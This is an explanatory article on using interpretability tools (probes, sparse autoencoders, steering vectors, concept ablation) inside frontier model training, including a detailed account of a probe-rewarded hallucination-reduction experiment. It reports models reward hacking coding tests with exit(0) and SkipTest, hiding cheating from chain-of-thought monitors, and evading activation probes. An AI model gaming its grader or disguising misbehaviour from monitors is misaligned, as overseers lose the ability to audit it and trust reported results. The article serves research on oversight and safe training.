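# Using interpretability in frontier model training: capability costs, engineering difficulties and the risks of the research

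## What training on internals is, and the three kinds of cost

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Researchers have mostly applied its tools to finished models, to explain an odd behaviour or to look for signs that a model is lying. Developers can also use these tools during training, either by scoring a model's internal state and feeding the score back into the training process, or by altering the internal state so that the model learns something different from the same data. "Training on internals" means any method of this kind, where "internals" are the numbers inside the network as opposed to the text it writes.

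Training on internals could help developers target properties that are hard to specify from the outside. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda gives the examples of whether a model did something for the right reasons and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. The case against is that developers may need the same tools to check the finished model, and training on internals may make those tools less reliable. Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, regards the research as a longer-term bet and would be very surprised if developers soon used these methods to train frontier models, the most capable ones.

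### How a model learns to cheat

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design the training process, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, and the network learns its abilities rather than having them written in by hand.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer to imitate. In preference learning, each example has two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more frequent. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. All training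 after pretraining is called post-training, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour.

Suppose a developer is training a model to repair faulty programs. The grader runs unit tests, which check whether the repaired code gives the right results, and awards one point if they all pass. The model can earn the point by repairing the code, but it can also call `exit(0)`, which ends the program at once and reports success, or raise `SkipTest`, which makes the testing software skip a test. Both tricks are examples of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts how OpenAI caught its models using both tricks and ended up blocking each one by hand.

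Training adjusts a model's weights to improve a number. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, that number is the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the target text. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, working backwards from the loss through each operation in the network, and then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation requires every operation between the weights and the loss to be smooth. A test suite isn't smooth, because it only passes or fails, so backpropagation can't compute a gradient through it. Reinforcement learning can still use the test results. It samples many attempts, scores them, and uses gradients only to make the better-scoring attempts more probable.

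Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the combined problem has a known solution, on which Bhalla and colleagues build. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model answers request x with y, r(x,y) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

so each answer's probability grows by a factor that depends on its reward and on nothing else about it. Some invented numbers show what follows for the coding model. Suppose that at the start it repairs the code honestly in 10% of attempts, cheats in 1% and fails in 89%, and that β is 0.2. Honest repairs and cheats both earn the point, so both grow by the same factor relative to failures (e⁵, about 148). The best policy repairs the code in 86% of attempts and cheats in almost 9%. The developer's dashboard shows a pass rate of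 95%.

### What there is to read inside a model

While the coding model works on a failing test, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Activations differ for every input, whereas the weights stay fixed until the next training step. Interpretability researchers search the activations for features, which are directions or patterns that correspond to a concept. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) justifies this search by arguing that a network that has learned to predict its data well should have come to represent the concepts that generated the data. It also cites evidence that a model can track a concept internally while failing to put it accurately into words. If so, the coding model may well represent internally whether the tests pass because the code works or because they never ran.

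A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such a mark. To build one, the developer collects a few thousand attempts, labels each as honest or cheating, records the activations, and fits a simple function (often just a weighted sum) that turns activations into a probability of cheating. The function is tiny and the model has already computed the activations, so running it takes very little extra compute. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Prasad and colleagues explain.

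A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other language models then examine what each feature responds to and name it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. One common way to compute it is to average the activations over cheating attempts and subtract the average over honest ones. Adding this vector should make the model cheat more, and subtracting it should make the model cheat less.

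### Ways to bring internals into training

The first and most direct method on Nanda's list is to add some function of the internals, such as the probe's score, to the loss and backpropagate through it. Because a probe is a smooth function of the activations, the developer can compute how to change each weight to lower the score. The score may fall because the coding model learns to cheat less, or because it learns to represent cheating in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

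The score can instead go into the reward, with no gradient passing through the probe. Training can then lower the score only by favouring low-scoring attempts that the model happens to sample. Bhalla and colleagues write the new reward as r′ = r − λs, where s is the score for the unwanted concept and λ sets its weight. In the invented example, if λ is 1 and the probe scores every cheat 1 and everything else 0, cheating drops below 0.1% and honest repairs rise to 94%. Prasad and colleagues used probe scores as rewards to reduce a language model's false claims, and ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights stay fixed during training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests a related method in which a lie detector guides preference learning, with the aim of catching deception before training reinforces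 it.

A developer can also leave the loss and reward unchanged and alter the activations during training, by adding a steering vector or deleting the direction that carries an unwanted concept. To keep the coding model from learning to cheat, the developer adds a vector that makes cheating more likely. Because the vector already makes cheating answers likely, examples that contain cheats put less pressure on the weights to produce them. The developer removes the vector after training. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept. They show that a prompt can have the same effect without any intervention on the internals, if it asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and the developer drops that request afterwards. They also count data filtering as a version of the same idea. Filtering counts as training on internals only when the filter is a probe or an SAE.

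Each of these methods works differently if the developer keeps retraining the tool, say by fitting a new probe every 100 steps. A fixed probe can become less accurate as the model's representations shift, and retraining updates the probe to follow them. Nanda expects retraining to make a method more effective, but it also worries him more because it seems likely to produce models that are hard to read with any probe. He thinks one could probably still fit a new probe after training against a fixed one.

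Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools and employs Prasad and his co-authors, goes further in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) and proposes splitting a gradient into parts and choosing which to apply. In its example, a model trained on many texts that solve arithmetic problems in pirate speech gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire takes each SAE feature, measures how closely its direction aligns with the gradient at each token, multiplies by how active the feature is there, and averages over the text. This gives each named feature a score. Some of the features concern mathematics, some concern pirates, and some concern incidental habits such as opening sentences with "So". A developer could then keep the mathematics parts of the gradient and discard the rest. Goodfire reports that simply deleting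 the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns to express the style in another way. The essay claims that other algorithms succeed and names published methods that inspired them, but it does not give an algorithm for the pirate case.

All of this differs from monitoring. If a team runs the same cheating probe on every attempt during a training run but only plots the result, the weights come out exactly as they would have without the probe. The distinction is less clear once people act on the plot. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studies a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The paper warns that developers who repair only the loopholes the monitor finds may be steering the model towards the ones it misses, though the researchers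 had found no empirical evidence of this effect.

### Capability, engineering and the ability to audit

Someone who calls one of these methods expensive may mean any of three costs, and an argument about one settles little about the others.

Capability cost is how much worse a model performs on useful tasks when trained with a method than after the same training without it. The pass rate alone can be a misleading measure of this. In the invented example, the probe penalty lowers the pass rate from 94.8% to 94.3% but raises the share of honest repairs by eight percentage points. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would record a small loss even though the model had become more useful.

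Another kind of cost is computing and engineering, which includes extra passes through the network, extra memory, and changes to the training stack (the hardware, software and procedures a developer uses to train its models). Goodfire accepts that any tool that runs during training must justify the computation it uses. Nanda expects the changes to be a "massive pain" at a frontier laboratory, though he concedes that a probe in the reward would be much easier to build than a probe in the loss. One commenter on his post estimated that the work would take a few days.

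The remaining cost is losing the ability to audit the model, which means checking after training whether it still does the unwanted thing. This happens through obfuscation, in which the model changes during training so that a detector stops firing although the behaviour remains. Suppose the probe in the invented example misses one cheat in ten. The missed cheats keep their full reward and become more common along with the honest repairs. Cheating ends up at about 1% of attempts, where it started, but the probe now misses roughly 94 cheats out of 100. The honest repair rate is still above 93%, so the capability figures would not alert the developer. This risk is the reason for interest in a held-out detector, an interpretability tool that developers keep out of training so that they can test the finished model with it.

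Baker and colleagues observed this combination in practice, though with text rather than internals. They penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The penalty improved the model's capabilities somewhat, but the model kept cheating and its chain of thought no longer showed signs of it, which made the model harder to audit.

Using internals can reduce computing costs when they replace something more expensive. Prasad and colleagues report that their probes cost about 90 times less per graded answer than the large language model with web search whose verdicts the probes had learned to imitate. That figure doesn't measure how readable the model remains after training, which seems to depend heavily on how the probe is used in training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), toxicity remained detectable after preference learning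 but not after supervised fine-tuning, although the measurements were noisy enough that the result needs repeating.

### Where the dispute comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the objection in 2022 in a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, which MIRI now publishes in edited form as *AGI Ruin*: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In March 2025 Mowshowitz, writing about the paper by Baker and colleagues, argued that developers should train on a model's final output and never on what they learn by interpreting how the model reached it. He called doing so "the most forbidden technique", and the name stuck. Goodfire's essay appeared in February 2026, and on 6 February the LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asked whether the company was managing the technique's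 risks properly. Steven Byrnes replied there and then at more length in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agreed with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward versions of the technique for language models, but defended research on a different, brain-like design. Nanda replied to the critics in his post from the same month, saying that nobody yet knows how much these methods damage interpretability tools and that researchers should find out. The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a training platform on which it had reproduced its probe-as-reward method. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), people on Twitter were quick to joke that somebody had finally built what the warnings were about.

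## Using a probe's score as a reward

The method that Goodfire reproduced on Silico comes from an experiment by Prasad and colleagues, who trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, to hallucinate less. Hallucinations are wrong or invented claims that a model presents as fact. Catching them takes a lot of work, because someone has to look up every date, name and citation in a long answer. Prasad and colleagues had this checking done once, then used probes in place of the checker during reinforcement learning.

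### From labelled claims to a reward

The team first had Gemma write about 84,000 long answers to questions on biography, law, medicine and similar subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then picked out the checkable claims and searched the web for evidence on them. It checked each claim twice, and the team treated a claim as undecided if the verdicts differed. This gave almost five million labelled claims, about 65 per answer. Gemini found support for 65% of them and none for 23%.

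Gemma could then maintain each unsupported claim, retract it by saying that it didn't know, or correct it by stating the right fact. It maintained about 40% of the claims, and Gemini judged only 15% of its attempted corrections successful. Retracting is easier, and 69% of its retractions succeeded.

The team used these labels to train four probes on the activations of the original Gemma. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false. Together they form the monitor. The other two supply the reward, by estimating whether a correction or a retraction has dealt with the error. Each step of reinforcement learning then runs as follows:

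1. The policy writes answers, and a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the same text.
2. The monitor reads the frozen copy's activations and flags claims that it rates at least 70% likely to be false.
3. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 alternative responses, each of which maintains, retracts or corrects the claim.
4. The frozen copy processes each response, and the matching reward probe turns the activations into a score.
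5. The training software compares each response's reward with the average for its group of 32 and makes the better responses more likely.

In one answer from the finished system, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. It then wrote that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition that year and that the reader should check the source. Gemini counted this as a correct retraction, because the Commission blocked the deal in 2019.

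The reward probes only estimate whether a response deals with the error, so a garbled or evasive response might still score well. To prevent this, the frozen Gemma also judges each response in the ordinary way, by reading a prompt and writing a verdict. It checks whether the response is legible, whether it gives away the fact-checking set-up, whether it really does what its label claims, and whether it identifies the error specifically. An illegible response earns −0.2, and a response that fails one of the other checks earns nothing. For the rest, write p for the probe's estimate that the response succeeds, and clip(z) for z forced into the range from 0.1 to 0.95. The rewards are

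correction: clip(p)

retraction: 0.65 × clip(p − λ)

The factor of 0.65 stops the policy from retracting everything. When λ is zero, a retraction that is 90% likely to succeed has an expected reward of about 0.59, so a correction has a higher expected reward if it is more than 59% likely to succeed. λ starts at zero and changes after each step by 0.2 times the difference between the share of retractions and a target of 40%. A stricter judge also caps the reward at 0.65 for corrections that replace the error with something too vague.

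These controls were needed because the policy at first learned to retract errors rather than fix them. By step 60 of 360, the share of correctly flagged errors that it properly retracted had risen from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed had fallen from 4% to under 3%. By the end, it properly retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The controls did not protect true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake. The published rules give no reward for maintaining a claim, and the trained policy left almost none of the wrongly flagged claims alone, whereas untrained Gemma left between 29% and 44% alone, depending on the run.

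### Why the probes read a frozen copy

If the reward probes read the policy's own activations, the policy could raise its score by changing how it represents bad corrections instead of writing better ones, even though no gradient passes through the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports this in a 4-billion-parameter model that lost reward whenever a probe on its own activations detected cheating. The model first learned cheats that the probe had never been able to recognise, which the paper calls semantic evasion. Later its activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores than it would have given the original model's activations on the same text, which the paper calls representation evasion.

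Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the incentive for representation evasion, because the reward then depends only on the words the policy writes. Semantic evasion is still possible, since the policy may produce wording that the probe wrongly scores as a good correction. The text judges make this less likely by rejecting strange responses. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, on this task, learning to correct errors was easier for the policy than learning to get high scores for bad corrections, though they accept that further training could change this.

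This approach requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory and running every text that needs a score through it. The extra memory and computation matter more as models grow.

### What the 58% consists of

The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on 999 test questions. This system includes the monitor, which keeps running after training. When the monitor flags a claim, the policy writes 32 responses. The system chooses the most common action among them and uses the reward probes to pick the best response of that kind. It inserts this response straight after the claim, and the policy continues writing from there, so the false claim stays in the text with its correction beside it.

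Averaged over three runs, untrained Gemma made 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. The trained policy made 15.8 on its own, which accounts for 10 percentage points of the reduction. It made only 9.6 when its corrections and retractions were added to the answer as it wrote, which accounts for another 35 points. The policy made fewer errors after it had just corrected itself. It also made slightly fewer claims overall (59 per answer instead of 64), but that explains only a small part of the drop. Through its corrections and retractions, the policy resolved about 3.1 of the 9.6 errors but wrongly disowned 0.9 true claims. The difference gives the remaining 13 points and leaves about 7.4 errors per answer.

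So 48 of the 58 points depend on the monitor at run time, and a developer who released only the trained weights would get the other 10. Training does not account for all of those 48 points, since untrained Gemma with the same monitor already achieves 31%.

| Set-up | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained policy alone, no monitor | 10% |
| Untrained Gemma with the monitor, responses placed in the answer | 31% |
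| Trained policy with the monitor, responses recorded but kept out of the answer | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reward probes' data, with the monitor, responses placed in the answer | 39% |
| Trained policy with the monitor, one response per claim, placed in the answer | about 57% |
| The same, choosing among 32 responses | 58% |

The supervised fine-tuning row is the most informative baseline, although it rests on one run. It used the same labelled corrections and retractions without reinforcement learning, and it left the model's own rate of false claims unchanged. Prasad and colleagues also had untrained Gemma write many responses to each flagged error and varied only how they chose among them. A single response succeeded 17% of the time. Choosing among 256 with the probes raised that to 34%, whereas choosing by grades from 1 to 10 that Gemma wrote for its own responses raised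 it only to 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on such written grades became more prone to hallucinate, but that run is weaker evidence because it was too expensive to repeat with the final method. Nobody has run the same training with Gemini itself as the grader, which would show how much accuracy is lost by using the probes instead.

The policy's improvement doesn't seem to come from giving vaguer answers. Without insertions, it made as many claims per answer as before, and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of about 1,000 blind comparisons. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The insertions do more harm, because in about 3% of answers a bad one disrupted everything after it. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the policy at one point wrote that it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing it and retracting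 what it had just written.

Gemini also graded the final test, using the same prompts and search tool that had produced the training labels, so the test would count any systematic mistake in Gemini's verdicts as success. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

### Whether the probes still worked after training

In validation, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it ranked a random false claim above a random true one 94% of the time. In use, 85% of the claims it flagged were false (its precision), and it caught 56% of the false claims in the answers (its recall). AUC and recall measure different things, so the gap between 94% and 56% isn't a straightforward drop, and a lower threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Still, a team that saw only the AUC would have expected the probe to catch much more than 56%.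 Conditions were harder in use because the probe relied on another probe to find the claims and had to read the trained policy's activations. The change of model seems to explain little of the shortfall, since the same monitor caught only 62% on untrained Gemma.

Prasad and colleagues also tested the reward probes, which had been used to train the policy. They had these probes choose among 32 responses using either the frozen copy's activations or the trained policy's. In both cases, around 55% of correctly flagged errors were fixed or retracted. This is encouraging for developers who want to discard the frozen copy after training, but the test was mild. A single response from the trained policy already succeeded 52% of the time, so a probe that could no longer rank responses would have lowered the rate by only a few points. Training also put no pressure on the policy to disguise its activations,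 because its reward never depended on them. The result therefore doesn't show that a reward probe would stay reliable if it were run on the policy itself during training.

A probe can also keep ranking examples well after its scores have shifted enough to mislead a monitor. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe on a starting model to detect whether an answer could be derived from the question, then applied it unchanged after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In ten runs that had collapsed, the probe's AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. But the average score for underivable questions had moved to the "derivable" side of the original cut-off, so a monitor using that cut-off would have misclassified many of them.

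The Gemma experiment is narrow evidence about training on internals in general. It covers one behaviour in one 12-billion-parameter model over 360 training steps. Goodfire, which ran the experiment, also has a commercial interest in the result.

### What the reward cost

Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps took 12.43 hours on 128 H200 processors, or about $3,818 at $2.40 per processor-hour. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the same number of grades from Gemini would have cost $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches. That estimate excludes Gemini's charges for processing the text and assumes that a more accurate grader would need as many steps.

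The larger omission is the price of the labels used to train the reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions to produce them. At the same $35 per thousand, those grades would cost around $23,000, which reduces the saving on a single run from 90 times to about 13. Checking the five million claims cost even more, but the monitor would need those labels whichever grader supplied the reward. Reusing the probes over several runs brings the saving closer to 90 times.

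Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, counted the attempts needed to label their probe's training data. They trained one model to invent programming puzzles of suitable difficulty for a second model. Scoring every puzzle by having the second model try it eight times took 53,664 attempts during training. A probe that predicted the outcome needed 22,592 attempts for its training data and none afterwards, about 58% fewer.

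### How this differs from an ordinary reward model

Most developers already train with a learned grader called a reward model, which also computes its score from activations. Nadaf explains in *reward-lens* (2026) that a reward model is a language model whose output layer, which normally scores every word in the vocabulary, has been replaced by a single weight vector w. The reward is w · h, where h is the activations that reach w, and a linear probe's score has the same formula.

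A probe differs from a reward model mainly in what training changes. To train a reward model, developers usually fit w and the network beneath it together, on pairs of answers with one marked as better. With a probe, they leave the network unchanged and fit only the readout, usually on labels for one specific concept. Prasad and colleagues argue that this makes a probe harder to exploit, because a whole network can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new text, whereas a small readout has to rely on concepts the model has already learned. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) give some evidence that models do learn such concepts. Using under 1% of the numbers in a layer's activations, they could predict whether a model would solve a problem. Setting the top 1% to zero in one of four early layers cut accuracy on a mathematics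 test from 75% to 20% on average, while zeroing a random 1% made almost no difference. They present these interventions as preliminary, and they used the finding to guide a model's search for answers rather than to train it.

The Gemma experiment doesn't settle whether a probe resists exploitation better than a reward model fine-tuned on the same labels, because it didn't include such a model as a baseline. Its probes were also larger than the term "probe" may suggest. The correction probe has 32 attention heads and was trained on 489,000 graded examples.

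*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on a related question, whether a probe can judge if answers to science questions meet a list of criteria. The researchers used the verdicts of GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, as the reference. A linear probe on a frozen model with 1.7 billion weights matched those verdicts with an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the same model's written verdicts. As the reward for reinforcement learning, the probe raised the policy's score on the criteria from 0.23 to 0.64. Written verdicts from a model almost five times as large raised it to 0.59 and took 10.7 times as long to produce.

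Part of the probe's advantage came from training on GPT-4o's labels, which the written judges had not done. After Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on such labels, its written verdicts rose to 0.71 on the science questions, and on a second, more uniform set they beat the probe by 0.90 to 0.88. The evidence therefore favours probes over written judges that haven't been fine-tuned on such labels, but it is weaker against judges that have.

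Wolf and colleagues give another reason to see a frozen probe as a kind of reward model. They kept the probe and its frozen Qwen model but replaced the policy with one from a different model family, Mistral. The share of useful puzzles still rose, from 5.2% to 9.6%. The reward can't have depended on reading the policy's own beliefs, because the probe never saw the activations of the policy or its ancestor. Developers can also run a probe on the policy itself, as Prasad and colleagues did with their monitor, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model because it is a separate network.

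### Later experiments

No outside group appears to have repeated the Gemma experiment. The closest follow-up is Wolf and colleagues' work on puzzle writing, which shares an author with the Gemma experiment. Their probe predicted whether a target model would solve a puzzle in one, two or three of eight attempts, on the theory that such puzzles teach the most. The probe was right only about 65% of the time on a balanced test set, but using its score as the reward still raised the share of puzzles in the target range from 10% to 20%, as measured by real attempts. Using the real attempts as the reward raised the share only to 14%, possibly because the probe gives every puzzle a graded score, while the attempts only show whether a puzzle falls inside the range.

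The puzzles also became less varied. After training, about 74% of them concerned sorting and ordering, up from 32%. They still had the right difficulty, so the policy hadn't exploited errors in the probe, but a set of mostly sorting problems is poor training data. Wolf and colleagues tried rewarding the lower of two probes' scores, which reduced the concentration to 69% but also lowered the share of useful puzzles to 17%. The same method worked better with a different target model, reducing the concentration from 67% to 54%. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved variety but reduced usefulness, and a run on mathematics problems with a weak penalty collapsed completely. Giving invalid puzzles a fixed penalty before applying the probe also helped.

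Wolf and colleagues also found that a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. Reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another, so a policy learns almost nothing from a probe that gives them all nearly the same score. The team therefore measured the variance of each probe's reward over 512 samples from the untrained policy. The variance ranged from 0.008 to 0.145 across the probes, and it predicted the gains from training better than accuracy did.

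Wong and colleagues also used probes against false claims, but in a less favourable setting. Their model wrote short biographies and received a higher reward for including more facts, which encouraged it to invent some. A penalty from a probe on the model's own activations didn't reduce the inventions, and a better-designed version reduced them only slightly. The probe caught 68% of inventions in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run. A strong language model reading the text did suppress the behaviour. The experiment differs from the Gemma one in too many ways to isolate the effect of the frozen copy, but it shows that fabrication isn't generally an easy target for probes.

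Probes can also assist reinforcement learning without supplying the reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a linear probe on the policy's activations to predict how well an attempt will turn out, which many training algorithms need as a point of comparison. Larger probes predicted no better overall, and the linear one took less compute to refit as the policy changed.

### Choices and warning signs

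Most of the failures above were visible in data the researchers had recorded. The most useful precaution is to periodically send a sample of the policy's current output back to the expensive grader, because a team can't tell from the reward curve alone whether the policy is improving or learning to exploit the probe's mistakes.

| Stage | Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Which grader to trust, and what to do with unclear cases | The grader contradicts itself on a second pass, or people who check a sample disagree with it |
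| Fitting the probe | Which layers to read, and how large to make the readout | The probe does well on held-out labels but gives similar scores to everything the policy writes |
| Flagging | Where to set the threshold | The monitor misses far more in live answers than in validation, or flags many true claims |
| Paying for responses | Which actions earn reward, and how much | One action crowds out the others, or the policy never stands by a true claim |
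| Reading activations | Frozen copy or policy | The same text gets different scores on the two models |
| Judging the text | What a response must satisfy before the probe's score counts | High-reward responses are garbled, vague or off the subject |
| Updating the policy | How strongly to penalise drift, and when to stop | Outputs converge on one topic, or the probe's score rises while the expensive grader's does not |
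| Using the model | Whether to keep the monitor and insert corrections | Answers derail after an insertion, or most of the benefit disappears without the monitor |

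## Editing activations and gradients during fine-tuning

A probe reward applies to answers the model has sampled. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers, and the model can learn unintended habits from them. The developer can rewrite the answers to remove those habits, or keep the data and edit the model's activations or gradients during training.

### Splitting a gradient into named parts

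In Goodfire's pirate-speech example, the developer wants the model to learn only the arithmetic. The score that Goodfire gives each SAE feature can be written as a formula. Let gₜ be the gradient at token t, taken with respect to the activations instead of the weights. Write d_f for the direction of feature f and z_f,t for its activity at that token. Over a text of T tokens, the feature's score is

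score(f) = (1/T) · Σₜ z_f,t (d_f · gₜ)

The part in brackets is an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a feature has activity 2 at some token, and its inner product with the gradient there is −0.3. Making the feature 1% stronger would change the loss by about 0.01 × 2 × (−0.3), or −0.006. A negative score therefore means a stronger feature would help the model predict the text, so training tends to strengthen it. However, a feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, even if training is about to switch it on. Goodfire calls the method "somewhat hacky" and wants better tools for reading gradients.

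Goodfire's longer-term idea is that a language model would read such scores for every training example and use a written set of principles to decide what the model in training should learn from it. Goodfire accepts that there are simpler ways to deal with pirate speech alone. A developer could write plain-English versions of the solutions and use preference learning to favour them, although this requires new data, unlike editing the gradient.

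The simplest edit removes the pirate direction from the gradient. If d has length 1, the edited gradient is

g′ = g − (d · g) d

An ordinary small step reduces the loss in proportion to |g|². With the edited gradient and the same learning rate, the reduction is proportional to |g|² − (d · g)². If the gradient has length 1 and its inner product with d is −0.6, the edited step still achieves 64% of the original reduction. Some of this reduction comes from better arithmetic, but the target text still contains pirate words, so training also strengthens every other direction that makes those words more likely. Removing part of the gradient at one layer also affects only the weights before it, so the weights after it can still learn to produce pirate words from the activations that remain.

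### "Not fighting backprop"

Goodfire's principle of "not fighting backprop" tells developers to avoid edits that oppose what the data push the model to learn. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda explains when an edit can be expected to hold. Training usually settles on the solution that is easiest to reach. Suppose the easiest one includes the unwanted behaviour and the edit blocks it. Training can then break the edit, which means learning the same behaviour by another route, or it can learn an acceptable alternative. If D stands for how hard each is to reach, the edit holds when

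D(breaking the edit) > D(acceptable alternative)

If no acceptable solution fits the data, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite and no edit is robust enough, so training will either get around the edit or fail to learn the task. If an acceptable solution exists, the edit only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn. Nobody can measure these difficulties in advance, so the inequality is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

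A model that writes plain English doesn't predict the pirate texts well, so there is no acceptable alternative way to fit them. There is one for the data that causes emergent misalignment, the problem that most of these methods address. Betley and colleagues discovered this problem in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions and expressed racist and sexist views. A model could fit the same data by writing insecure code and otherwise staying as it was. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that general misalignment is easier to learn, because it takes smaller changes to the weights and is more stable. An edit therefore has to make general misalignment harder to learn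 than writing insecure code alone.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a small test with one case of each kind. The researchers fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a medical language model, while blocking some of its SAE features. Blocking features related to mortality made its predictions worse than standard fine-tuning did, while blocking the same number of features related to artefacts in the data made them better. The predictions presumably needed the concept of mortality but not the artefacts. This agrees with the principle, but the test measured only predictive performance, so it doesn't show whether the model relearned the blocked concepts in another form.

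### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Helena Casademunt, Nanda and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer first identifies a few directions that represent the unwanted concept. If V is a matrix whose columns are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, CAFT replaces the activations h during training with

h′ = h − VVᵀh

Later layers then can't read the concept from those directions, so training can't lower the loss by using it there. Backpropagating through the deletion also removes the directions from the gradient. After training, the developer stops deleting them. If the method has worked, the model has learned a solution that doesn't use the concept, so restoring the directions changes little.

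Nanda says only that CAFT seems to "somewhat work", and an independent comparison found it weaker than some alternatives. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested it in nine set-ups, on models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. In each set-up, the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data were harmful advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. On average, CAFT was worse at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one than either preventative steering or inoculation prompting, in which a prompt requests the unwanted behaviour only during training.

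Two features of the design may have put CAFT at a disadvantage. In five of the nine set-ups, the training answers themselves displayed the unwanted trait, such as writing in capitals or using a cipher. A model without the trait could not fully fit those answers, so removing the trait worked against the gradient updates. In some set-ups, the researchers also chose the best of several variants of other methods, but they reported only one version of CAFT. The results varied greatly between set-ups, and the averages have wide confidence intervals. Riché and colleagues measured traits and coherence rather than scores on general benchmarks, so their comparison provides little evidence of how much CAFT reduces a model's wider capabilities.

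Somebody also has to find the right directions in each new model before using the method. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives this as CAFT's drawback compared with stopping training early, although it says CAFT offers the better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait instead of deleting it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). The "evil" vector e is the average difference in activations between answers written under an evil prompt and under a helpful one. During training, the activations at one layer become

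h′ = h + αe

where α is the strength. The developer removes the vector when training ends.

A simplified example shows why adding an "evil" vector during fine-tuning can make the finished model less evil. Suppose the training answers display a trait at level 5, and the contributions from the vector and the weights simply add up. If the vector contributes 3, the weights only need to learn 2, and the model shows the trait at level 2 once the vector is removed. If the vector contributes 5, the weights have nothing to learn. If it contributes more than 5, the weights must learn to suppress the trait. Contributions in real networks don't add up so neatly, but the example explains why a weak vector only partly prevents the model from learning the trait, and why a strong one can suppress the trait more than the developer intended.

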